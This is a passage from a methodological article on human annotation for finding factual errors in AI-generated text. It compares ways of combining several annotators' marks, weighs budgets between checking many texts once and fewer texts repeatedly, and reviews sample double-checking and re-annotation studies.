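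The two studies differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most. But a comparison within one study suggests that easy access to the right evidence has a large effect. When Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter had two people check the same basketball summaries, both marked nearly all the wrong numbers but little more than half of the other errors. The texts, annotators and density of errors were the same, but a number is much easier to look up than an opinion. Medical answers contain many claims that are hard to look up, so recall would probably be lower than in basketball even with screened annotators.

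## How should the marks of several annotators be combined?

A third annotator can raise or lower recall, depending on how researchers combine the marks. A majority vote of three has higher recall than a single annotator when annotators find most errors. If they miss most errors, the vote discards much of what they found, and only the union of their marks has higher recall than a single annotator.

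### Majority and union in numbers

Suppose three annotators each find an error with probability $p$, and one annotator's success has no effect on the others'. All three find it with probability $p^3$. Exactly two find it with probability $3p^2(1-p)$, because any of the three could be the one who misses it. The error survives a majority vote in both cases, so the majority's recall is

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3$$

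The union loses an error only if all three miss it, so its recall is

$$1-(1-p)^3$$

With $p$ = 0.85, about the recall measured in the basketball study, the majority finds 94% of the errors and the union 99.7%. With $p$ = 0.20, as in the medical study, the majority finds 10%, half as many as one person alone, and the union 49%. A majority vote finds more errors than one person only when $p$ is above 0.5. Below 0.5, adding annotators makes the vote worse, and a majority of five with $p$ = 0.20 finds only 6%.

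The same formulas give the false-alarm rate if $p$ is instead the probability that an annotator marks a correct statement. For example, if 100 of 1,000 statements are wrong and each annotator marks 1% of the 900 correct ones, each annotator raises 9 false alarms.

| Recall of each annotator | Rule | Real errors listed | False alarms listed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | one annotator | 85 | 9 | 90% |
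| | majority of three | 94 | 0.3 | 99.7% |
| | union of three | 99.7 | 27 | 79% |
| 20% | one annotator | 20 | 9 | 69% |
| | majority of three | 10 | 0.3 | 97% |
| | union of three | 49 | 27 | 65% |

With thorough annotators, the union finds only six more real errors than the majority, but with annotators who miss a lot it finds 38 more. In both cases it also adds about 26 false alarms.

Careless annotators can make the union much worse than this. In a study of hotel advertisements, Schmidtová and colleagues had two crowdworkers mark errors in each of 496 texts. Experts reviewed 20 marked spans of each error type and found that slightly over half contained no error.

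### When annotators overlook the same errors

Real annotators are unlikely to miss errors independently, because some errors are harder to notice than others. Suppose each of three annotators finds the 80 easiest errors out of 100 and has a 25% chance of finding each of the other 20. Each annotator's recall is still 85%, but a majority now finds only 83% of the errors, slightly fewer than one person alone. The union of their marks includes 92% of the errors, compared with 99.7% if they missed errors independently.

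When three annotators each have a recall of 20%, shared misses lower the union's recall but raise the majority's. If their misses are independent, the union has a recall of 49% and the majority 10%. If each annotator instead finds 80% of an easy quarter of the errors and none of the rest, the union's recall falls to 25%, little more than that of one annotator, while the majority's rises to 22% because the annotators more often find the same errors.

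In the medical study, a second annotator flagged 23% of the sections that the first had flagged, barely more than the 20–21% of listed errors that one annotator found. In the example with the easy quarter, the second annotator would flag 80% of what the first had flagged. So the medical annotators seem to have missed listed errors fairly independently, but shared misses could still be common among errors that aren't on the list.

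### Scarecrow: ten annotators per paragraph

In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) dealt with low recall by hiring ten annotators per paragraph. Their method, Scarecrow, has ten categories covering language problems as well as factual errors. They used it on 1,308 news paragraphs written by people or by the long-superseded models GPT-2, Grover and GPT-3. Annotating each paragraph cost $35, or $3.50 per annotator.

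Dou and colleagues' annotators marked an "encyclopedic" error only if they already knew the statement was wrong, as in "Japanese Prime Minister Justin Trudeau". They did not look anything up, and had a separate label for statements they would need to search for. Dou and colleagues measured agreement on tokens in two ways.

| Error type | Alpha | Share of marked tokens that at least two of ten annotators marked |
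|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedic | 0.98 | 12% |
| Commonsense | 0.88 | 20% |
| Bad math | 0.99 | 30% |
| Off-prompt (unrelated to the opening sentence, or contradicting it) | 0.71 | 61% |

Dou and colleagues report an alpha of 0.98 for encyclopedic errors, although 88% of the tokens marked as such errors were marked by only one of the ten annotators. Alpha is normally low for rare labels. It was probably high here because they calculated it for each paragraph and averaged the results. In samples of 50 GPT-3 paragraphs, the ten annotators together made only about 14 encyclopedic marks, so most paragraphs had none and probably counted as perfect agreement.

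For rare error types, they advise treating each annotator as a "high precision, low recall judge" and looking at everyone's marks together. The evidence for low recall is strong. When they scored one annotator against the combined marks of the other nine, recall on encyclopedic errors was 3%. But precision was only 22%, compared with 88% for off-prompt text. The remaining 78% of what the annotator marked as encyclopedic errors may be real errors that one person in ten happened to know about, or false alarms. The claim of high precision comes from pilot studies, and these agreement figures don't confirm it for factual errors.

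With ten annotators, researchers can also choose a threshold between majority and union. If each annotator has a recall of 20% and the false-alarm rate from the earlier example, a majority of six finds under 1% of the errors. The union finds 89% but adds 86 false alarms. Requiring at least two marks finds 62% with four false alarms.

Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026), in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, had five AI models mark errors in answers about images, and compared keeping marks with at least one, two, three or four votes. Requiring two votes gave the best overlap with human marks in all four languages tested. But the best threshold depends on the annotators, so researchers need some texts with known errors to choose it.

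### Verifying the marks

Researchers can also use the union of the marks as a list of candidate errors. After the annotators have worked independently, a researcher merges marks that refer to the same error, and someone then checks each mark against evidence and deletes the wrong ones.

It is better to combine annotators' marks error by error than character by character. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) includes a French answer claiming that a black sheep in a photo is grazing. All three annotators objected, but one marked four phrases totalling 90 characters, another marked two longer stretches, and the third marked the whole answer, 168 characters. Keeping every character that anyone marked gives 168, a majority vote gives 127, and requiring all three marks gives 74. In this dataset, Ehsan and colleagues found that 80–86% of the marked characters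 were marked by only one of three annotators. Some of that disagreement is about where an error begins and ends, since some annotators also marked correct details next to an error.

In the example with 1,000 statements, a verifier would check 126 marks from the thorough annotators or 76 from the less thorough ones. A perfect verifier would remove every false alarm and keep every real error, but could not add the 51 errors that all three of the less thorough annotators missed.

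Adjudicating only the disagreements takes less work if annotators are thorough. All three would mark the same 61 errors, which leaves 65 marks to review. With a recall of 20%, they would almost never all agree, so 75 of the 76 marks would still need review. The annotators can also adjudicate their own disagreements, as in *HalluVerse25*, where the two annotators discussed each one until they agreed on a label.

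Both methods depend on the person who makes the final decision. That person should also review some statements that were not flagged, for comparison. If the annotators miss many errors, the list of candidates needs an additional source, such as the LLM judge in the medical study. Cecil and Freedman compare their approach to tests of search engines, in which assessors judge the results that the competing systems return.

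### Estimating each annotator's reliability

A majority vote gives every annotator equal weight, although some are more careful than others. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the right answers, and applied the method to patient records.

The calculation starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority label. It then estimates how often each annotator departs from those answers, uses these rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. For labels of "error" and "no error", the odds that a statement is wrong are

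$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\prod_{\text{marked it}}\frac{r_j}{f_j}\times\prod_{\text{did not}}\frac{1-r_j}{1-f_j}$$

where $\pi$ is the prevalence of errors, $r_j$ is annotator $j$'s recall, and $f_j$ is the share of correct statements that $j$ marks. Suppose only one of three annotators marks a statement. With the rates from the example, the statement is wrong with probability 18% if each annotator's recall is 85%, but 59% if it is 20%. The method would therefore act like a majority vote for thorough annotators and like the union for those who miss a lot.

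However, it needs plenty of data. With two annotators who label the same statements, there are five unknowns (the prevalence, two recalls and two false-alarm rates) but only three independent frequencies to estimate them from. With three annotators there are seven of each, so three is the minimum, but no frequencies are left over to test whether the annotators' mistakes are independent. The estimates are also unreliable when errors are rare. If there are 100 errors and each annotator finds 20, any two annotators will have only about four in common.

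*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) uses a simpler model to identify annotators who answer without trying. MACE assumes that an annotator either tries and is always right, or picks a label without regard to the truth. On three language tasks with ten labels per item, it was right on 93%, 94% and 99% of items, compared with 90%, 93% and 99% for majority vote. In fact-checking, MACE could treat an overlooked error as not trying, with "no error" as the default label. But it also starts by assuming that all labels are equally common, which is far from true when errors are rare.

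*Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, by Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, tested six such models on four datasets, none of them about fact-checking. Models that allowed for differences between annotators generally did best, but those that estimated each person separately could overfit. Pulling each estimate towards the group average can reduce this problem. Another model, GLAD, adds a difficulty score for each item. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), GLAD treats missed errors and false alarms as equally likely, which is a poor fit for annotators who miss many errors but raise few false alarms.

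Most of these models also assume that annotators make mistakes independently. If everyone overlooks the same errors, the model will treat those statements as correct and overestimate everyone's recall. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the dependence between the votes of LLM judges, which may share prompts and weaknesses. But no model can identify from the votes alone which unmarked statements are wrong.

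Dawid and Skene's method can also be used more modestly, to screen annotators. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* describes using it after a first round of annotation for TRIVIA+ to remove several weak annotators before labelling the rest of the data.

### Keeping all the labels

Researchers can record the share of annotators who marked an error instead of choosing one answer. Schmidtová and colleagues did this for hotel advertisements, with 19 to 22 usable judgements per text. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for error detectors that had only three annotators per text. The organisers scored detectors partly on how well the detectors' confidence followed the share of annotators who marked each character, and partly on overlap with the union of the annotators' marks.

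Three labels are weak evidence of whether people are really divided over a statement. Three annotators would disagree 27% of the time about a clear statement that 10% of annotators would get wrong, and they would agree 28% of the time about a disputed statement that divides annotators 60 to 40.

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, studied how many labels are enough, using sentence pairs that each had 100 labels for whether one sentence follows from the other. About ten labels per pair gave a model most of the benefit in predicting the overall share of each label, but the model needed 20 to 50 to learn which pairs people disagree on. The numbers may differ for fact-checking, which involves looking up evidence.

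Another option is to score a detector against the single annotator it matches best. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* introduced this measure after the UCSC team (2025) relabelled part of Mu-SHROOM and found that their marks overlapped the reference by only 43% on average. The measure doesn't penalise a detector for choosing one of several reasonable readings, but it can reward one for matching a careless annotator.

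### Is disagreement about facts noise or information?

The argument for treating disagreement as noise is that most factual statements are true or false whatever annotators think. Cecil and Freedman compared the first annotators' labels with the medical experts' verdicts on the adjudicated sections. In 70% of comparisons, the annotator had passed a section that the expert judged wrong, and the opposite happened in under 3%. Differences of opinion would probably be less one-sided, although the experts did lean towards judging sections wrong. Huang and Lane looked at 2,524 spans that were on reference lists but that a detector had missed completely. GPT-5.4 classified 64% of these as mistakes by the human annotators, but this result comes from only one model.

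Other researchers think disagreement sometimes shows that a statement is ambiguous. Mickus, Zosa and colleagues (2024), in *SemEval-2024 Task 6*, had five people judge whether a reference supported each of 4,000 short texts. Annotators split on 29–32% of the items. In one case, the verdict depended on whether "cigarette" means only tobacco or anything people smoke, much like the dispute over "frontcourt" in the basketball study.

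But Mickus and colleagues caution that some of the splits may come from having only five annotators. If every item had a clear answer and each annotator got it right 78% of the time, five annotators would still split three to two on 29% of items, so we can't tell from the number of splits how many items are ambiguous.

In fact-checking, the share of annotators who mark an error also depends on how easy it is to notice. If recall is 20%, one annotator in five will on average mark a definite error, and a detector trained to match that share would learn to be only 20% confident that it is an error. To separate oversight from ambiguity, researchers can show a disputed mark and its evidence to the annotators who left the statement unmarked. If they agree that the statement is wrong, the disagreement came from oversight and the error belongs on the list. If they understand the reason for the mark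 and still disagree, it makes sense to keep both labels and the reasons for them.

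## With a fixed budget, is it better to check more texts once or fewer texts three times?

The answer depends on what the checks are for. Checking more texts once is usually better for estimating a system's average error rate or finding out which of two systems makes fewer errors. Extra annotators are more useful when someone has to approve a particular text. When the checks produce a reference list for testing automatic tools, single checks can rank the tools correctly only if annotators find most of the errors. For all of these purposes, checking more texts does not reveal the errors that annotators overlook.

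### Estimating a system's average error rate

Suppose a researcher takes $N$ of a system's texts, has $K$ annotators count the errors in each, and averages all the counts. Annotator $j$'s count for text $i$ is

$$x_{ij} = \mu + t_i + a_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average count over all texts the system might write. The term $t_i$ is the difference between text $i$ and that average, since some texts contain more errors than others. The last term, $a_{ij}$, is the annotator's deviation, which might come from a moment of inattention.

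Averaging the $K$ counts for one text divides the variance of the annotators' deviations by $K$. It leaves $t_i$ unchanged, because all $K$ annotators read the same text. Averaging over $N$ texts then divides both parts by $N$:

$$\text{variance of the mean} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{text}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{annotator}}}{NK}$$

The budget fixes the total number of checks, $NK$, and therefore the second term. The first term depends only on the number of texts, so one annotator per text always gives the smallest variance.

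For example, suppose the budget pays for 90 checks, which would cost about $860 at the rates of the basketball study. The number of errors has a standard deviation of 5 between texts and 3 between annotators reading the same text. The standard error, the square root of the variance above, measures how far the estimate typically is from $\mu$.

| Design | Variance from texts | Variance from annotators | Standard error |
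|---|---|---|---|
| 90 texts, one annotator each | 25/90 = 0.28 | 9/90 = 0.10 | 0.61 |
| 45 texts, two annotators each | 25/45 = 0.56 | 9/90 = 0.10 | 0.81 |
| 30 texts, three annotators each | 25/30 = 0.83 | 9/90 = 0.10 | 0.97 |

With three annotators per text, the researcher would need 75 texts and 225 checks to match the precision of 90 single checks.

Checking each text more than once can be better if texts are expensive or scarce. With these standard deviations, a second annotator is worth adding only if preparing a text costs more than about 5.6 times as much as checking it once. This is rarely true of generated text, which costs almost nothing to produce. But if a publisher has only 30 leaflets and is not interested in any others, the sample contains every text, so the variance between texts no longer matters. Using three annotators per leaflet instead of one then reduces the standard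 error from 0.55 to 0.32.

Researchers can also make a budget cover more texts by checking only part of each one. *LongEval* tested this in 2023 on 120 long summaries, most of them by models that are now outdated. Three annotators judged every small unit of each summary, and *LongEval* then recalculated the scores from a random half of the units. These scores ranked the summaries in much the same order as the full scores did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89 (1 means an identical order), but the standard deviation between annotators rose by 30–40%.

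*LongEval* warns that partial checks may not work for texts with very few errors. Such texts are more common now than in 2023. If a text contains one error, checking a random half of the text will miss it half the time. Doubling the error counts still gives the right average over many texts, but a poor estimate for any one of them. Checking half the text may also save less than half the time, because almost all the annotators said they had to read the entire source document first.

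### When a few annotators do all the checking

The variance formula assumes that every check brings a new, unrelated deviation. In practice, some annotators are consistently strict and others consistently lenient. If $J$ annotators share the work equally, this adds a third term to the variance:

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{strictness}}}{J}$$

Using more annotators reduces this term, but checking more texts doesn't. Suppose that annotators' strictness varies with a standard deviation of 2 errors per text, in addition to the deviations in the earlier example.

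| Design | Standard error without differences in strictness | Standard error with them |
|---|---|---|
| 90 texts, all checked by one person | 0.61 | 2.09 |
| 90 texts, divided among three people | 0.61 | 1.31 |
| 30 texts, each checked by the same three people | 0.97 | 1.51 |
| 90 texts, divided among 15 people | 0.61 | 0.80 |

Checking more texts once is still better than checking fewer texts three times, but the number of annotators now matters more. With three annotators, the standard error cannot fall below 1.15, no matter how many texts they check. However, a larger group of annotators is harder to screen, and most applicants in the basketball study failed its test.

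Ignoring differences in how strict annotators are can also make two equally good systems look different. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, simulated comparisons of such systems with 100 documents and three judgements per summary. They varied the number of annotators from 3 to 300 and applied common significance tests, which treat every judgement as independent. With few annotators, the tests found false differences up to eight times as often as they should have. Steen and Markert recommend mixed-effects models, which estimate differences between annotators and documents as well as between systems. Another solution is to split the work among separate groups of annotators, so that each group's results are independent of the others'.

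### What more texts cannot repair

If each annotator finds 85% of the errors and raises no false alarms, a system with a true average of 20 errors per text will appear to have 17. Checking 900 texts instead of 90 reduces the standard error from 0.61 to about 0.19. The 95% confidence interval would then be roughly 16.6 to 17.4, which is narrow but excludes the true average.

Averaging three annotators' counts doesn't solve this problem, since the average is still 17. If the annotators miss errors independently, a majority vote raises the count to 18.8, and including every error that at least one of them marked raises it to 19.9. So 30 texts checked three times can give a better estimate of the true number than 90 texts checked once, because a standard error of about 0.9 matters less than a bias of 3.

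False alarms partly hide the missing errors. If the annotators' precision is 95%, their 17 real errors come with about 0.9 false ones, and the measured average is 17.9. In general,

$$\text{true average} = \text{measured average}\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

At the medical study's precision of 87% and recall of 21%, annotators would report about a quarter of the errors on the medical experts' list.

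A researcher who doesn't know the annotators' recall can have a random subset of the texts checked more thoroughly and use it to correct the estimate:

$$\text{corrected mean} = \bar{x}_{\text{all}} + (\bar{y}_{\text{subset}} - \bar{x}_{\text{subset}})$$

where $x$ is the count from a single check and $y$ is the count from the thorough one. Suppose one annotator checks each of 60 texts and finds 17 errors on average. Two more people check 15 of those texts, which brings the total to 90 checks. In these 15 texts, the single annotator found 18 errors on average and the combined list has 21. The corrected estimate is 17 + (21 − 18) = 20. The subset alone would have given 21, because it happened to contain slightly worse texts than the rest.

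The correction removes the bias but may not save much money. If the thorough check finds every error and the shortfall in the single counts has a standard deviation of 3, the standard error is about 0.93. Checking 30 texts thoroughly would also take 90 checks and give 0.91. The subset design is clearly better when the single counts follow the thorough ones more closely, with a standard error of 0.73 if the standard deviation is 1.5. It also saves more if the thorough check includes an expensive expert.

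*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) develops this idea for a cheap, inaccurate rater, such as an LLM judge, and an expensive, more accurate one, such as a person. Its methods divide a budget between the two so that the estimate is unbiased and as precise as possible. They save the most when some examples are much harder to rate than others.

But "unbiased" here means that the estimate matches, on average, what the better rater would have reported. If the thorough check finds only 95% of the errors, a true average of 20 will be estimated as 19, and the missing error will not be visible in the data. The estimate can also be too high if the thorough check uses a broader definition of error, as the adjudicators in the medical study seem to have done.

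The correction also fails if researchers choose the subset because the texts look suspicious, unless they know each text's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. A correction calculated for one system may not suit another whose errors are easier to spot. If errors are rare, the subset may contain too few to draw any conclusion from. With one error in every ten texts, 15 texts would contain one or two.

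### Comparing two systems

Missed errors distort a comparison less if annotators miss the same share for both systems. If they miss 15% of errors, true averages of 20 and 16 become 17 and 13.6, so the gap shrinks from 4 to 3.4 but the order stays the same.

An annotator's consistent strictness also cancels out if the same person checks both systems' texts for a given input. If one annotator checked all of one system's texts and another checked all of the other's, the difference in their strictness would be added to the measured difference between the systems. If strictness varied between annotators with a standard deviation of 2 errors per text, this would typically shift the comparison by 2.8 errors per text.

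The study closest to error marking is about translation. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators mark errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems. Three translators checked every system's version of 181 documents, which gave nearly 140,000 ratings of short segments. Riley and colleagues simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, and measured how often a repeat of a study agreed with the direction of every significant difference in the original.

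For a fixed budget, Riley and colleagues recommend using one annotator per text, assigning all systems' versions of a document to the same annotator, and giving annotators equal workloads. Their annotators often disagreed about single documents. For English–Chinese, the average Kendall's tau between two annotators' rankings of the systems was 0.29 on a single document but 0.85 over all the documents they shared. They caution that other tasks may have different sources of noise.

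Steen and Markert also found that, for the same money, one judgement per summary compared systems more reliably than several. In their experiment on the coherence and repetitiveness of summaries, sixty annotators per task each judged a small block of summaries. Alpha was only 0.18 to 0.43, depending on the question and the type of scale. Yet when they split the data into two halves with no annotators or documents in common, the systems' scores in the two halves correlated at 0.91 to 0.98.

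Both studies support single checks for ranking systems, but neither shows that annotators find the same share of every system's errors. Suppose system A makes 20 errors per text, mostly wrong numbers, and annotators find 90% of them. System B makes 24 errors per text, in subtler wording, and annotators find 70%. The measured averages are 18 for A and 16.8 for B, so the worse system looks better. Checking more texts would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong ranking. In the basketball summaries, annotators agreed much less on wording than on numbers, which suggests that the share of errors found could realistically differ this way.

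The number of texts needed to compare models depends on the size of the difference between them. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, asked people to rank news summaries written by three now-outdated models, FlanT5-XXL, StableLM and GPT-4. They collected rankings for 100 articles from each of three sources, then repeatedly drew smaller samples. The preferred model in samples of 50 was always the same as in the full 100, although the strength of the preference varied considerably.

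This is weak evidence that 50 texts are enough for fact-checking. Shaib and colleagues measured which summary people preferred, and preferences changed with the purpose. StableLM beat GPT-4 in 21% of comparisons overall, but in 76% when annotators chose the summary that best captured the main details. The samples also came from the same 100 articles, so they don't show whether new articles would have given the same results. One model won only 54% of its comparisons with another. If that were its true win rate, it would lose most of the comparisons in about a quarter of new samples of 50 independent comparisons.

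### Testing automatic tools

An error detector that labels claims as right or wrong is a binary classifier. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied how to spend a fixed budget of imperfect human labels when comparing two such classifiers. A researcher can buy one label for each of many items, or several labels for each of fewer items and take a majority vote. Dorner and Hardt proved that for a sufficiently large budget, one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the better classifier. They also searched more than four billion combinations of settings with smaller budgets and found no exception.

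In a simplified version of the argument, suppose each label is right 80% of the time, so right labels exceed wrong ones by 60 percentage points. A majority of three is right 89.6% of the time, which widens the margin to 79 points, or 1.32 times as much. Labeling three times as many items once each instead makes an average more precise by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.73. A majority of three never widens the margin by a factor of more than 1.5, so it is always better to check more items once.

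The result assumes that, for every item, a label is more likely to be right than wrong. Annotators who find only 20% of errors break this assumption because they label most wrong claims "correct". Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are wrong. Detector X flags 70 of the errors and 10 correct claims, so it makes 40 mistakes. Detector Y flags nothing, so it makes 100. The table shows how many mistakes each detector would appear to make if annotators never marked a correct claim as wrong and missed errors independently of X.

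| Labels used to score the detectors | Recall of the labels | Apparent mistakes by X | Apparent mistakes by Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 100% | 40 | 100 |
| One thorough annotator | 85% | 46 | 85 |
| One annotator who misses most errors | 20% | 72 | 20 |
| Union of three such annotators | 49% | 60 | 49 |

Single checks rank the detectors correctly if the annotators are thorough. If the annotators miss most errors, the useless detector scores higher than X, even when the errors found by three annotators are combined. In this example, X scores higher only if the labels have a recall above 57%. Researchers would do better to improve the labels of fewer texts than to collect more labels of the same quality.

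Dorner and Hardt make an exception for studies that need a classifier's exact accuracy instead of a ranking. Such studies are common in fact-checking, where a company may want to know a detector's precision before using it. If annotators catch 85% of errors and raise no false alarms, a perfect detector will appear to have a precision of only 85%. Their other exceptions are expensive items and labelling errors that favour the worse classifier. For instance, a detector that misses the same errors as the annotators will look better than it is.

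### Why some studies call for ten or more annotators

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the advice to check each text once, as it recommends more than ten labels per item in many cases. The study used data on toxic comments, unsafe chatbot conversations, offensive language and tweets about jobs to simulate two models. Model A gave labels in the same proportions as people did, while model B's labels included random noise. For each total budget, the researchers varied the number of labels per item and tested whether A's advantage over B was significant.

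The answer depended on the metric used to score the models. Accuracy compares a model's most common label for an item with the most common human label. Total variation compares the proportions of every label, so a model that calls a comment toxic 60% of the time scores best if 60% of people do too. The table shows the smallest budget that was enough at one noise level, and the best number of labels per item at that budget.

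| Dataset | Accuracy: total labels | Accuracy: labels per item | Total variation: total labels | Total variation: labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive language | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For accuracy, one or two labels per item were best in four of the five cases. The exception was a question with 12 possible answers. Another simulation based on the toxicity data used 2,500 labels in total. Model A had the higher accuracy 86% of the time with one label per item, 70% with five and 65% with ten.

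In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) used a similar simulation for numerical ratings. Their seven datasets covered toxicity, hate speech, abuse, misogyny and product reviews. They found that even five to ten ratings per item were often too few, and that up to 100 could be worthwhile. With 1,000 items, a test based on the average distance between a model's ratings and people's ratings needed at least 25 annotators per item. A test that counted the items on which each model came closer to people's ratings generally benefited more from extra items.

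These recommendations make sense when researchers want to measure the spread of opinion. Homan and colleagues say that in their setting "the ground truth is a distribution". If half of all readers find a comment offensive, that proportion is the right answer, and one label isn't enough to estimate it. The standard error of the estimate is 16 percentage points with 10 labels and 5 points with 100.

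By contrast, the share of annotators who mark a factual error often reflects how easy the error is to notice. More annotators would measure that share more precisely, but the researcher needs to know whether the statement is wrong, and one person with the right evidence can determine that. The high numbers of annotators do apply to statements that people read in different ways, if the aim is to learn how many readers would be misled. Many annotators can also help when each finds few errors, as in Scarecrow.

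The designs with the most labels per item would also be impractical for factual errors. For toxic comments, 1,000 labels at 120 per item cover only about eight comments. If a tenth of claims are wrong, a sample of eight claims will contain no errors 43% of the time. The simulation works with so few items because model B's noise affects every item, whereas a text generator's mistakes affect only a few claims. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try other kinds of noise or confirm the results with newly collected data.

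Pandita, Welty and colleagues' finding about individual annotators is more relevant to fact-checking. The earlier simulations treated every label as if it came from a new person, but *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (May 2026) drew samples from real labels and kept track of who had given them. In the toxicity data, the same people had labelled batches of 20 comments. When the simulation preserved those batches, the budget needed to detect the better model rose from 500 labels to 2,500 for accuracy, and from 500 to 1,000 for a measure that compares proportions.

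This is the same problem as strictness in the variance formula, since 20 labels from one person contain less information than 20 labels from different people. In the toxicity data, one label per comment was still best for measuring accuracy. But for 350 chatbot conversations that all 123 annotators had labelled for safety, measuring accuracy took 5,000 labels and worked best with 40 per conversation. So even for accuracy, one label per item isn't always best when opinions differ. Each fact-checker also checks many texts, so a study that ignores who checked what will probably overstate how certain its results are.

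### Approving one particular text

If a hospital wants to publish one leaflet, the variance between texts doesn't matter, and only additional checks of that leaflet can help. In the earlier example, one annotator's count for a given text has a standard error of 3, and averaging three annotators' counts reduces it to 1.7.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) provides a real example from another field, rating whether language learners' responses suit the social situation. Reliability, the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between responses, was 0.69 for one rater and 0.87 for the average of three. These figures apply to ranking the responses, so they leave out consistent differences in raters' strictness. If each response has to reach a fixed standard, those differences matter too, and the reliability calculated from the study's variances is 0.62 for one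 rater and 0.83 for three.

For a leaflet, though, a reliable score is less useful than a complete list of errors. Suppose the leaflet contains three errors. One annotator with an 85% chance of finding each error will find all three only 61% of the time, while three such annotators working independently will together find all three 99% of the time. If each annotator has only a 20% chance of finding each error, the three together will find them all just 12% of the time, so a hospital that relied on them would usually publish a leaflet with at least one mistake.

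## Can one annotator be enough if other checks are added?

One annotator can be enough if that person finds most errors, or if an added check can find the ones they missed. Some cheaper arrangements can't find those missed errors. Double-checking a sample shows how much one annotator misses but doesn't correct the other texts. Bringing in another person to settle disagreements never reveals an error that everyone overlooked. Reviewing a finished set of marks or starting from a model's suggestions can catch missed errors, but only if people still search the unmarked text.

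### Double-checking a sample

In the simplest arrangement, one annotator checks each text and another independently checks some of the same texts. Krishna, Wallace and colleagues (2024) did this in *GENAUDIT* to evaluate a tool that suggests corrections to summaries. They divided 90 documents between two annotators and had both check the summaries of a third of them. That takes about 120 document checks, instead of 180 if two people check everything or 270 if three do. Annotators also saw different models' summaries of the same document one after another, so they didn't have to reread the document each time.

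In the 232 summaries that both annotators checked, kappa was 0.63 for which words to remove or replace. About 4% of the words in the study's summaries were wrong. At that rate, a kappa of 0.63 means that when one annotator rejected a word, the other rejected it too about 64% of the time. This overstates how well they agreed independently, because both saw the tool's suggestions, which covered about 40% of the words that annotators rejected. If both accepted all of those suggestions, each annotator rejected only about 40% of the remaining words that the other rejected.

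Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *MISSCI*, ran a pilot study to decide whether one annotator was enough. Their annotators read fact-checking articles, not generated text, and labelled links to scientific publications that a false claim had misrepresented. In the pilot, two annotators labelled the same links, with an alpha of 0.73. Of the links that either annotator labelled as misrepresented, one annotator alone found 78%, or 96% if links the annotator had labelled "misrepresentable" also counted. Glockner and colleagues considered this good enough and had one person label each remaining link, which saved about 7,800 labels compared with labelling everything twice.

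The 78% probably overstates one annotator's recall, since the list leaves out any link that both annotators missed. If 78% is the average for the two, they both marked the same 57% of the links on the list, and each marked about 72% of the links that the other marked. The 72% is a better estimate of recall if they missed links independently.

The 96% doesn't describe the final dataset either. Glockner and colleagues left out links labelled "misrepresentable", which meant that someone could misuse the publication but hadn't. A second annotator could have checked just those 425 links, which would have recovered many of the missing links with a small fraction of the work of double-checking everything. Fact-checkers could similarly let annotators flag statements they are unsure about for a second check, although this doesn't help with errors they don't notice.

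Single labels suited the project because it needed good examples rather than a complete list. At least two annotators later worked on each selected link, so they could remove links that didn't belong but couldn't restore missing ones. At that stage they reconstructed the faulty reasoning behind each claim, and one annotator found only 72.5% of the reasoning errors in the final version.

A sample checked by two annotators can also be used to roughly estimate how many errors both missed. In the nine basketball summaries that Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter had two people check, one person marked 53 errors other than wrong numbers, the other marked 66, and 43 were the same. The first person found 65% of the second person's errors. If the first person also found 65% of all such errors, there were about 81 in total. Together the two marked 76, so both missed about five. The number they missed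 is probably higher, because some errors are hard for everyone to notice.

Researchers who need an average error rate can use the sample to correct the estimate for all the texts. But finding errors in the sample doesn't fix those in the other texts, so this isn't enough when every text has to be right.

### Reviewing a finished set of marks

A second annotator can edit the first one's marks instead of annotating the text from scratch, or the first annotator can return to their own marks. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches in *MQM Re-Annotation* with professional translators, who marked translation errors rather than factual ones. Reviewers could delete, change or add marks, and didn't know who had made the original ones. The table gives deletions and additions as percentages of the original marks, with the range across two language pairs.

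| Who made the original marks | Deleted | Added |
|---|---|---|
| The same translator | 10–11% | 30–41% |
| Another translator | 21–25% | 55–59% |
| An automatic system | 25–29% | 174–202% |

Even translators who reviewed their own work added far more marks than they deleted. Their first pass contained only about 70–75% of their final marks. Agreement between separate groups of translators rose after the reviews, which suggests that many of the added marks were right. A second pass by the same person may be worthwhile when nobody else is qualified, though it can't correct a mistaken belief.

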